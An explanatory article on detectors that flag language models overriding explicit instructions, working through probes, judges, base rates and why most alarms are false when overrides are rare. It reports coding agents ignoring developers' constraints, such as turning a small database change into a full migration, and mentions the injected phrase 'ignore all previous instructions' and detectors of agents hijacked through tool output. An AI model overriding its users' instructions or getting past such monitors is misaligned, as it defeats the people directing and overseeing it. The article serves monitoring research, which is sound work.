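# Detecting instruction overrides when they are rare: false alarms, base rates and alarm thresholds

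## What is an instruction override, and how are its detectors built and tested?

An instruction override occurs when a language model violates an explicit, applicable and feasible instruction because a learned pattern or default prevails over it. Models learn these patterns in training, first from large collections of text and later from examples of good answers and from ratings. The patterns usually make models useful, but they cause problems when someone has asked for something different. Developers and researchers build detectors, which are programs that predict an override before the model answers or flag it afterwards. Most published tests of these detectors use prompts designed to provoke violations, and violations often make up about half of the cases. Overrides are much rarer in ordinary use, and this difference largely determines whether an alarm is worth checking.

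Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) for a minimal script to process data that have already passed validation, but the agent adds edge-case checks because careful code usually has them. Or suppose an operator tells a model to answer only in JSON, a structured format that programs can parse, and the model replies in prose, which the receiving program cannot use.

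The coding example comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and sorted the breakdowns by cause. One cause is "default-driven override", in which the agent follows its trained default, or general good practice, instead of a preference the developer has stated. The paper separates this from vague requests whose gaps the agent filled in wrongly, lost context, and a residual class of non-compliance for which the log shows no reason.

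Inability is the easiest explanation to rule out, because one can give the model the same instruction with nothing opposing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 41 pairs of contradictory demands, such as JSON or prose, and past or present tense. Given one demand alone, each of the eight models complied at least 94% of the time, so inability explains little of what they did when the demands conflicted. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem. The technique is nearly the same as for override detectors, but it is used there to detect inability.

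A model can also have a legitimate reason not to follow an instruction. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) rank the sources of instructions from highest to lowest: the system prompt (the operator's standing orders), the user, earlier conversation, and the output of tools. An instruction is active unless it conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source. If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French, a model that answers in English for that reason has not overridden the user's request.

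Forgetting an instruction is harder to separate from overriding it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to do so with 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles. One puzzle said that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, so the population would never grow, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and solved the well-known Fibonacci puzzle instead. A second language model checked whether the altered conditions appeared in the first fifteen paragraphs of the reasoning, and one of the accuracy measures counted only the cases where they did. The distinction is still unclear, however. Kariyappa and Suh told one model to answer only in English, inserted harmless conversation, and then asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of trials with one inserted exchange and in none with eight. When asked directly whether the messages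 conflicted, the same model was right almost every time, so it could still find the instruction even when it no longer followed it.

Deciding that a default caused an episode is still a judgement. In a sample of 100 episodes from Tang and colleagues, two researchers agreed on the cause in 65%, and the language model that labelled the whole dataset matched their reconciled answer in 72%. The default-driven label also includes at least one episode that does not count as an override under the definition above. In that episode, an agent working in PowerShell chained commands out of habit with a Bash symbol that does not work there. The developer had said nothing about shells, so the agent broke no explicit instruction.

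### What detectors take as input, and when

A detector can run before the model has written anything, using either the text of the prompt or the model's hidden states. Kariyappa and Suh's input monitor uses the text. While the main run of the model starts to answer, a second run checks whether the latest message clashes with a higher-ranking instruction. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for a token (a word or part of a word). Researchers often use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which summarises the whole prompt and, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes, is one linear step from the scores for the first token of the answer.

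An alarm at this stage can stop a bad answer before anyone sees it, but it is a forecast, and the outcome can change during a long stretch of reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues forecast whether the model GPT-OSS-20B would answer correctly. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, the AUROC of their forecasts fell from 0.78 to 0.64. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) These figures don't apply directly to overrides, but overrides are plausibly also harder to forecast when a model reasons for longer.

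Other detectors run after the response is complete and examine the hidden states computed over it. They can catch a violation that begins halfway through, but they need access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have when a company offers the model only through its interface.

A judge is a language model that labels conversations according to a written rubric. It needs only the transcript, and its quality depends a good deal on the rubric. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that contradict training habits, raised its judge's accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing a judge model and a prompt layout for each type of instruction and adding scoring examples. Judges also supply training labels for the other detectors, but researchers prefer a short program, called a verifier, when a rule can determine the label, such as whether a response parses as JSON.

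### How a linear probe works

The linear probe is the simplest detector that uses hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the model on thousands of prompts and saves one layer's hidden state *h* at the last prompt token. The model then writes its answers, and a verifier labels each one 1 for a violation or 0 for compliance. In the small model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, *h* is a list of 2,048 numbers and can be taken at any of 29 depths.

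Next the researcher rescales the numbers so that all of them vary over a similar range, and fits one weight per number, together written *w*, plus a constant *b*. The probe's output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up. The fitting procedure looks for weights that bring p close to 1 for violations and close to 0 otherwise. It minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong, plus a charge for large weights that discourages fitting the accidents of the sample. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given prompt lies.

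Detectors should be judged on prompts outside their training data. Researchers usually divide the prompts into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate. Near-duplicates have to stay in the same part. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a probe for which all hidden states from one question were kept together, because they are so similar that splitting them would make the test unfair. Researchers repeat this process at each layer, and papers tend to report the best layer.

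A probe can score well by picking up something as simple as the length of the prompt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. The baseline for judging the probe is therefore 0.657 rather than 0.5. Even a good probe doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction *w*.

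### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

A detector scores each turn, meaning one model response, and raises an alarm if the score is at or above a threshold that people choose. Each turn either contains an override or does not, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an imaginary test set of 2,000 turns.

| | Override | No override | Total |
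|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| No alarm | 50 (false negatives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of overrides that the detector flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of turns *without* an override that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real overrides, here 950 of 1,000 alarms, or 95%. Prevalence (π), or the base rate, is the share of all turns that are overrides, which is 50% in the table.

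People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. Both are 5% in this table, but only because the two columns have equal totals. The running example from here on is an invented deployment with 100,000 turns a day, of which 100 are overrides, so π is 0.1%. Even if the same detector kept its recall and false-positive rate there, its precision would be much lower.

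### Three tests on conflicting instructions

A conflict set is a test set of prompts in which an instruction conflicts with another instruction or a habit. Balp-Straffon and colleagues built theirs by putting one of two contradictory demands in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapping them. They combined 41 pairs of demands with 50 tasks and 25 mixtures of wording, which ranged from bare statements to user messages telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Across the eight models, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 0.10 (Llama-3.1-8B) to 0.96.

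For the probes on Llama-3.1-8B, they kept only responses that clearly followed one side, then discarded cases from the larger class until the split was 50/50. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives that the detector correctly doesn't flag. Comparing the average hidden states of the two classes gave 0.81, a standard logistic probe 0.92, and a method that also corrects for how the hidden-state values vary together 0.97. A classifier given only the prompt's metadata (which pair of demands, which wording, which way round) reached 0.80. Much of the accuracy is therefore available without looking at the model's hidden states, but the remaining 17 points are a real gain, because the probe fell to chance with shuffled labels. The method reached 0.951 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 on gpt-oss-20b, but both peaks came from hidden states of tokens the models had already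 generated, so they are not pure forecasts.

A balanced accuracy of 0.97 also doesn't determine the false-positive rate. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.97, and so does one with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. On the same benign inputs, the second detector raises five times as many false alarms.

*Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the false-positive rate directly. Its detector, ELCD, runs after the response is complete. It joins the hidden state of the final token to the average hidden state over the response and passes the result through a small neural network, which outputs a score called energy. Training pushes the energy of violating responses above that of compliant ones by a fixed margin. A rule-based verifier supplied the labels, and people audited a random sample.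 The data cover eight kinds of constraint in both directions, with 100 normal and 100 conflict cases for each direction.

With the threshold set at 95% recall, Mistral-7B had a false-positive rate of 2.67% on kinds of conflict seen in training, Phi-3 had 35.11%, and the three other models had between 5% and 16%. On kinds of conflict absent from training, such as translation tasks, the rates rose to 16.59% for Mistral-7B and 45% for Phi-3. Rival detectors mostly did far worse, with rates around 90% on the kinds seen in training. One of them was a weak judge that put a fixed safety question to a language model and used the probability of the answer "no" as the score. Its result is little evidence of how well a current model with a careful rubric can do.

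The ELCD results have two weaknesses. First, the normal cases have an empty user message, so a detector could score well partly by picking up the presence of a second instruction, whether or not the model followed it. Second, Ma and colleagues give Phi-3 an area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall) of 0.995, but with equal classes and 35% false positives at 95% recall, that area cannot exceed about 0.987. Either the classes were unequal or one of the figures is wrong.

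An earlier set of probes did not use balanced classes. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 120,000 prompts with contradictory demands about language, length and keywords. In some prompts, the system message contradicted the user's message. In others, the user's message contained both demands and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, a scientific journal and a blog, or a majority and a minority. The probe used the last prompt token to predict whether the response would obey the primary demand, the secondary one or neither. It reached an AUROC above 0.89 in every setting.

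That figure pools the three classes, which inflates a probe's score when one class dominates. If 80% of responses fell into one class and 10% into each of the others, a classifier that ignored the hidden states and always output those shares as its probabilities would score 0.85. Without the class frequencies, we can't tell whether 0.89 is a strong result.

### Why researchers balance the classes

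Some of the reasons for balancing are practical. A 5,000-case balanced set, the size Balp-Straffon and colleagues used, needs 2,500 violations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding them would mean checking 2.5 million turns, or 25 days of traffic in the invented deployment. Training is also harder when positives are scarce, because a probe that never raises an alarm is already right 99.9% of the time, and fitting can improve little on that accuracy. With equal classes, chance accuracy is 50%, which makes it easy to see whether a probe has learned something. These are good reasons to balance when testing whether hidden states carry the information at all, as most of this research does.

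A detector trained on balanced data can still be tested on unbalanced data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains its probe on balanced classes, although only 17% to 28% of its cases were positive, and reports AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of positive cases.

A balanced test doesn't measure the precision an operator would see or how often overrides occur. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user so often in the artificial test that violations outnumbered non-violations, the reverse of ordinary use, and balancing the classes meant discarding some of the violations.

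Small test sets also make low error rates hard to measure. Ma and colleagues' design leaves roughly 320 normal cases for testing, so each false alarm raises the false-positive rate by about 0.3 percentage points. A rate of 0.1% is too low to detect reliably in such a sample, but in the invented deployment it would still mean about 100 false alarms a day, as many as there are overrides. The normal cases are also short exercises written for the test, so the error rates may not hold on real traffic.

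### Conflicts between instructions, and conflicts with habit

All three studies set one written demand against another. In an override as defined at the start, the prompt may contain only one. For example, nobody asked for edge-case checks, and the model's tendency to add them comes from training. A monitor that searches the prompt for contradictory messages would find none in such a case, and there is no direct counterpart to the metadata that predicted four fifths of outcomes in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study.

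The two situations overlap. A model that regularly follows the user over the system prompt also has a learned tendency, and a few of the 41 pairs set an odd demand (begin each sentence with the next letter of the alphabet) against an instruction to write normally, where habit surely helps one side. But the evidence that a probe for one kind of conflict works on another is poor. In Zeng's experiments, the direction that predicted the outcome of system–user conflicts was distinct from the directions for conflicts framed by authority or consensus. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on one category of constraint and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is chance, and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b. These results give little reason to expect that a probe trained on conflicts between written instructions will work on conflicts between an instruction and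 a habit.

*Inverse IFEval* provides test material for habits. Its 1,012 questions in English and Chinese ask for things models rarely see in training, such as code without comments and advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks. In September 2025, overall scores on the English half ranged from 30% to 76%, so models at that time produced many failures. However, the benchmark ranks models, and its published results include no test of hidden-state detectors.

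Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, come closer to a controlled experiment on a single behavior. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it meant another, for 870 ordered pairs of words, and measured which word the model then preferred for filling a blank. The instruction alone raised the probability of the newly assigned word from near zero to 59%. One later sentence that used a word in its ordinary sense could reverse the preference. It is debatable whether that counts as an override, because a reader might also take the later sentence as a sign that the instruction no longer applied. If a detector were trained on such cases, its training labels would have the same ambiguity.

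## Why are most alarms false when overrides are rare?

In the invented deployment, the model produces 100,000 turns a day, of which 100 are overrides. The detector can raise a false alarm on any of the other 99,900 turns. Even if it seldom does so on any one turn, it can raise far more than 100 false alarms a day.

### Counting the alarms

If 100 of 100,000 daily turns contain an override, a detector with a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.03 flags 97 of them. (Its specificity, the share of turns without an override that it doesn't flag, is also 0.97.) It also flags 3% of the other 99,900 turns, which makes about 2,997 false alarms. Reviewers would receive 3,094 alarms a day, 97 of them real, so precision is 97/3,094, or 3.1%.

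These rates are only an illustration. The best probe of Balp-Straffon and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but different combinations of recall and false-positive rate can produce that score. In the deployment, a detector with that score would have a precision of 8.7% if its recall were 95% and its false-positive rate 1%, but only 1.9% if its recall were 99% and its false-positive rate 5%.

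The general formula comes from replacing the counts with shares of all turns. Real alarms make up π × recall of all turns, and false alarms make up (1 − π) × false-positive rate. Precision is the real alarms divided by all alarms:

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate)

The next table applies the formula to the same detector at four levels of prevalence, with 100,000 turns in each row.

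| Prevalence (π) | Overrides | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 48,500 | 1,500 | 97% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,700 | 2,700 | 78% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 970 | 2,970 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 97 | 2,997 | 3.1% |

False alarms only double between the first row and the last. Precision drops so far mainly because real alarms fall from 48,500 to 97.

The table uses the same recall and false-positive rate at every prevalence. This is correct if the overrides and ordinary turns in real traffic come from the same two populations as those in the test set, and only their proportions differ. Real traffic may well differ in other ways, in which case precision could be higher or lower than the table shows.

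### The same rule in odds

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds, meaning the number of overrides divided by the number of other turns. Before the detector runs, the odds that a turn is an override are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. These are the prior odds. The posterior odds are the odds once an alarm has sounded, here 97 real alarms to 2,997 false ones. Writing out where those two numbers come from gives

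97 / 2,997 = (100 / 99,900) × (0.97 / 0.03)

or, in general,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is recall divided by the false-positive rate. It is how many times more likely an alarm is on an override than on any other turn. Here it is about 32. Multiplying it by the prior odds of an override, 1 to 999, gives odds of roughly 1 to 31 that an alarm is correct, which is again a precision of 3.1%.

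On a balanced test set the prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. This makes it easy to convert a published precision to a deployment with a different base rate. The imaginary detector in the first section had 95% precision on balanced classes, or odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying by the deployment's prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 1 to 53, or a precision of 1.9%.

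Alarms are still informative when precision is low. A random sample of 3,094 turns would contain about three overrides, while the 3,094 flagged turns contain 97. Turns without an alarm are also slightly less likely to contain an override than before, since only three overrides remain among 96,906 turns. But somebody has to read about 32 flagged turns for every real override.

Some detectors of other problems have much lower likelihood ratios than 32. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read an agent's log after a session for signs that an attacker took control by planting instructions in a tool's output. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, with 12.2 false alerts for every real one. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. If both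 error rates held at a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%.

This is hard to notice from the literature. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, gives an even weaker result. If 2% of entries are bad, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false. A flag only roughly doubles the odds that an entry is bad. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad entries, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged so many good ones.

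### How low the false-positive rate has to be

An operator can turn the formula around and ask which false-positive rate would give a tolerable precision:

false-positive rate = recall × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

If half the alarms are to be real, the last factor is 1, so the false-positive rate must equal recall times the prior odds. With a recall of 0.97, that rate is about 1% when π is 1%, and about 0.1% when π is 0.1%. In the deployment, the limit is 97 false alarms a day among 99,900 turns. If nine alarms in ten are to be real, the limit falls to about 11 a day, a rate close to 0.01%.

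*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the same figure for language models that label content against a platform's policies. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of the detections false. The people who tune the models' prompts therefore minimise the false-positive rate while keeping recall at or above a set minimum.

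Raising recall improves precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate does. If developers improved the detector until it caught all 100 overrides, with the false-positive rate still at 3%, precision would rise from 3.1% to 3.2%. If they instead cut the false-positive rate to 0.3% and kept recall the same, there would be about 300 false alarms and precision would be 24%. Even a detector that missed half of the overrides would have a precision of 33% if its false-positive rate were 0.1%.

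Doubling recall and halving the false-positive rate have the same effect on the likelihood ratio. But a recall of 0.97 can grow by only 3% before it reaches 1, while a false-positive rate of 3% can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. The stricter detector does miss 50 overrides a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm they do.

Police in Cardiff had this problem in 2017, when they used facial recognition at the Champions League final. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software scanned about 170,000 people and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for persons of interest. Of those flags, 2,297 were false positives, which was only about 1.4% of the crowd but 93% of the flags.

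Accuracy, the share of all turns that a detector classifies correctly, hides this problem. The detector with 0.97 for both rates is 97% accurate, but one that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, so choosing between them by accuracy would favor the one that misses every override.

### One detector on three sets of dates

The precision figures from *HALLMARK* and from Abbasi and colleagues are calculated for an assumed base rate. Studies that compare the formula with actual results are harder to find, because the comparison requires knowing which alarms were real. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) made this comparison in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They studied financial event data, so their error rates don't apply to language models, but the arithmetic is the same.

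Their detector scanned S&P 500 stock index futures prices for sudden two-minute moves and treated each one as the moment of an economic announcement. Official calendars showed which announcements had taken place. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate dates.

| Candidate dates | Number of dates | Share with a real announcement | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
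| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 1.000 |
| First Friday of each month (jobs report) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation report) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 0.183 |

The detector's precision in the third pool was 0.183, and the formula gave 0.177. Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two pools would have expected about 0.955, the average of its precision in those pools.

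That agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues put the recall they had measured in the third pool into the formula. Recall was about 66% there but 90% on the Federal Reserve dates, so recall can change between pools too. With 90%, the formula would have given 0.23, which is still far closer to the truth than 0.955.

The detector's perfect precision on the Federal Reserve dates gives no information about its false-positive rate, because every one of those dates had a real announcement and so no alarm could be false.

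The detector would fire on 36% of two-minute windows in which nothing had happened, because its threshold was ten standard deviations of price moves over one second. Over two minutes, a randomly wandering price typically moves about eleven times as far (the square root of 120). In a simulation, Huang and colleagues compared this detector with one whose threshold was three correctly scaled standard deviations, which gave a false-positive rate of 0.27%. When 2% of the windows contained a real event, 5.3% of the first detector's alarms were real, compared with 88.2% of the second's.

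### Scoring every turn of a long session

So far each turn has counted separately. Users tend to work in sessions of many turns, however, and a detector that scores every turn gets many chances to be wrong about the same session. Let q be the false-positive rate per turn. If errors are independent, a session of n turns without any override passes with no alarm with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

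1 − (1 − q)^n

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the probability of at least one false alarm when a surveillance system screens n innocent people as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the false-positive rate per person. The same formula applies to the turns in a clean session. With 50 turns and a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, the probability is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At 3% per turn, about 78% of clean sessions would have at least one false alarm. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean sessions, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.02%.

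Changing the unit from turns to sessions also changes the prevalence. Suppose the 100,000 turns form 2,000 sessions of 50, and the 100 overrides fall in 100 different sessions. Then 5% of sessions contain an override, compared with 0.1% of turns. With a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, the detector flags about 98 of those 100 sessions and about 750 of the 1,900 clean ones. Precision is only slightly higher for sessions (12%) than for turns (9%), despite the much higher prevalence, because the false-positive rate rises from 1% per turn to 39% per session. A precision or false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit it refers to.

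Errors within a session are probably not independent. If a user spends an afternoon on an unusual file format that the detector mistakes for a violation, the detector will tend to repeat the mistake. In an extreme case, it might raise an alarm on every turn in 1% of clean sessions and on no turn in the rest. The false alarm rate per turn would still be 1%, but only 1% of clean sessions would have a false alarm. In a milder case, 10% of clean sessions might have some feature that triggers a false alarm on one turn in ten, while the rest have no false alarms. About 10% of clean sessions would then have a false alarm.

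Clean sessions average half a false alarm each in all of these cases. Positive correlation concentrates the same number of alarms in fewer sessions. Pollanen writes that positive dependence makes at least one false alert more likely, but it makes one less likely when the individual rate is fixed. This concentration can help reviewers, who may be able to dismiss fifty alarms from one session at a glance. It also makes their workload less predictable, since one popular new template could set off hundreds of false alarms on the day users adopt it.

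Correlation also affects recall. When a model breaks the same standing instruction on several turns, scoring each turn gives the detector several chances to flag a violation. The extra chances raise recall less if whatever made the detector miss the first violation also makes it miss the later ones.

### The base-rate fallacy

The probability that an alarm is real depends partly on how common overrides are. Psychologists call ignoring this the base-rate fallacy. For example, someone might conclude that an alarm is 97% likely to be real because the detector catches 97% of overrides. This confuses the probability of an alarm given an override with the probability of an override given an alarm.

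Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned clinical psychologists against ignoring base rates in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they had noticed colleagues treating the sensitivity of a diagnostic sign as its predictive accuracy. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began studying the problem in laboratory experiments in 1973.

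Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, tested whether people take base rates into account, using a problem about taxis. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was green. The witness identifies either color correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds of green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, or a probability of 41%. When people were asked for the probability that the cab was green, their median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy.

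Bar-Hillel ruled out several simple explanations, such as the order in which the facts appeared, and concluded that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant to the case at hand. A reviewer reading a flagged transcript could plausibly do the same, since an override rate of one turn in a thousand seems to have nothing to do with this particular turn.

Professional training only partly protects people from overestimating the chance that a positive result is correct. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians estimated this chance at 70–80% for a screening mammogram, when it was 7.8%. Giving people counts instead of probabilities helps somewhat. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with counts,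 compared with 4% with probabilities.

Stefan Axelsson brought the argument to computer security in a 1999 conference paper and a longer article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. Overrides in the running example are fifty times as common. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Reducing recall to 0.7 would lower precision only to 58%. Instead raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000, which still sounds excellent, would produce 100 false alarms a day and a precision of 2%. Axelsson concluded that such systems were limited by how well they could suppress false alarms. Erbacher complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*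 (2022) that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate needed to be.

Axelsson also doubted that a security officer would keep responding to a system whose alarms were usually wrong, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security at the time, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

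## How often do deployed models override explicit instructions?

The 0.1% prevalence in the running example is invented. The closest figures from real use come from logs of coding agents, and a rough calculation from them suggests that developers visibly object to an override in 0.1% to 0.4% of turns. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mostly because logs seldom record why an agent ignored an instruction.

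### Two factors behind the base rate

An override requires a conflict: an instruction applies to the turn, and a habit would lead the model to do something else. Prevalence is therefore a product:

prevalence = share of turns with a conflict × share of those conflicts that end in an override

In the invented deployment, the 100 daily overrides could come from 1,000 conflicts, 10% of which end in an override, or from 200 conflicts, half of which do. Every turn in a conflict set contains a conflict, so the measured rate is the share of conflicts that end in an override, not the share of all turns. If one deployed turn in 500 contained a conflict, a model that violates half the instructions in such a set would have an override prevalence of 0.1%.

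The split also matters for false alarms. With 1,000 conflicts a day, the model obeys an instruction that goes against its habit 900 times, compared with only 100 times when there are 200 conflicts. A detector probably mistakes these turns for overrides more often than it does ordinary turns.

The share of turns with a conflict is hard to observe, because many instructions ask for something the model would have done anyway. Measuring it requires running the same task without the instruction, which studies of real logs don't do. At best, these studies estimate the share of turns with a conflict multiplied by the override rate in those turns. Constructed tests estimate the override rate when there is a conflict.

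### Default-driven overrides in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring the product. Of their 20,574 sessions, 14,789 are chat histories that developers saved with a tool called SpecStory and published on GitHub. The other 5,785 come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire.io. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and 8,300 at the command line.

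GPT-5.4 read each whole session and extracted 29,896 records of developers correcting the agent or objecting to its work. In a second pass, it checked whether the quoted evidence supported each record and kept 16,118 (53.9%). About 39% of the rejected records contained criticism of the agent although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Another 36% listed something as not done that the agent might have done outside the visible log.

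The number of episodes depends heavily on how strict the second pass is. When Tang and colleagues removed the descriptions of invalid records from its prompt, it kept 74% of records in their test instead of 56%, and 27 of 30 newly accepted records were false positives. In a sample of 200 records kept with the full prompt, two experts judged 93% to be genuine.

Of the 16,118 episodes, 38.33% violate an explicit constraint from the developer. In one of these, the developer wanted a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. But only 2.44% of episodes carry the label "default-driven override". In some of those, agents refused to call an available language model because their knowledge of which models existed was outdated. The judge could not determine a cause for 26.85% of episodes, and another 36.49% went into the residual class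 of unexplained non-compliance.

### From episodes to a rate per turn

Tang and colleagues do not turn these shares into a rate of overrides, but their figures allow a rough calculation. About 393 episodes (2.44% of 16,118) were default-driven, or 1.9 per 100 sessions, but some of these, like the PowerShell episode, involve no explicit instruction. Defaults caused about 4.9% of the constraint violations, which is roughly 300 episodes, or 1.5 per 100 sessions.

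A detector that scores turns needs a rate per turn. The paper reports 0.132 episodes per user turn (one message from the developer) in editors and 0.051 at the command line. Default-driven overrides make up 2.63% of episodes in editors and 2.10% at the command line. Multiplying each share by the matching number of episodes per turn puts these overrides at about 0.35% of user turns in editors and 0.11% at the command line.

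The multiplication is exact only if the per-turn rates are total episodes divided by total turns. The paper gives no formula and discusses these rates alongside its session-level measures, so they could instead be averages of each session's own ratio, which would give short sessions more weight. The first reading is plausible because it would imply an average of about 6.5 developer messages per editor session and 13 per command-line session, which fits the reported medians of 3 and 5 if some sessions are much longer. One turn can also contain two episodes, and one episode can span several turns.

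The cause labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. Many of the residual failures may well come from habit, which is rarely visible in a log. If every violation of an explicit constraint counted as an override, the rates would be 4.3% of user turns in editors and 2.5% at the command line. For the detector with a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 3%, precision would be 3.4% at a prevalence of 0.11% and 59% at 4.3%. An operator who doesn't know which prevalence is closer to the truth can't tell whether the detector is usable.

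The default-driven label also has a base-rate problem because it is so rare. The 100 episodes on which Tang and colleagues checked the judge's causes would contain only two or three default-driven ones, too few to measure its accuracy on them. If the judge wrongly gave the label to 1% of the other episodes, about 157 of the 393 episodes labelled default-driven would be false positives. Correcting for such errors requires more hand-labelled cases.

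A coding agent also takes many steps in a single user turn. The current release of *SWE-chat* contains over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine calls per prompt. If an operator scored each step separately and a typical override happened in one step, prevalence would be several times lower than the per-turn figures.

The averages probably also overstate the rate at the end of the period. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted number of episodes per user turn fell by 0.000264 a day, or about 0.12 in total, which is nearly as large as the editor average of 0.132. Part of the fall may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn. Constraint violations made up a growing share of the remaining episodes in both settings.

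### What the logs leave out

Tang and colleagues count a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They miss failures that developers quietly undo, fix by hand or never notice, so their count of overrides is too low. An unwanted edge-case check in a long file, for example, may easily go unmentioned. These omissions probably also distort the shares of each failure type, because developers complain more readily about a broken constraint than about a small bug they can fix themselves. The 38.33% may therefore overstate the share of failures that are constraint violations, even though many violations go uncounted.

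Counting every user objection as an override would greatly overestimate the rate. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in 50% of turns, but much of this is ordinary back-and-forth about code that doesn't work yet.

The sample is also self-selected, because everyone in it chose to log their sessions. They all worked in public repositories, so private projects and work inside companies are missing. About 69% of the *SWE-chat* data comes from one agent, Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user in that dataset the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent meticulously. Such people probably state more constraints than average and complain more when an agent breaks them, which would raise the measured rate. But Tang and colleagues note that early adopters make little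 use of weaker agents, which would lower it. The net effect is unknown.

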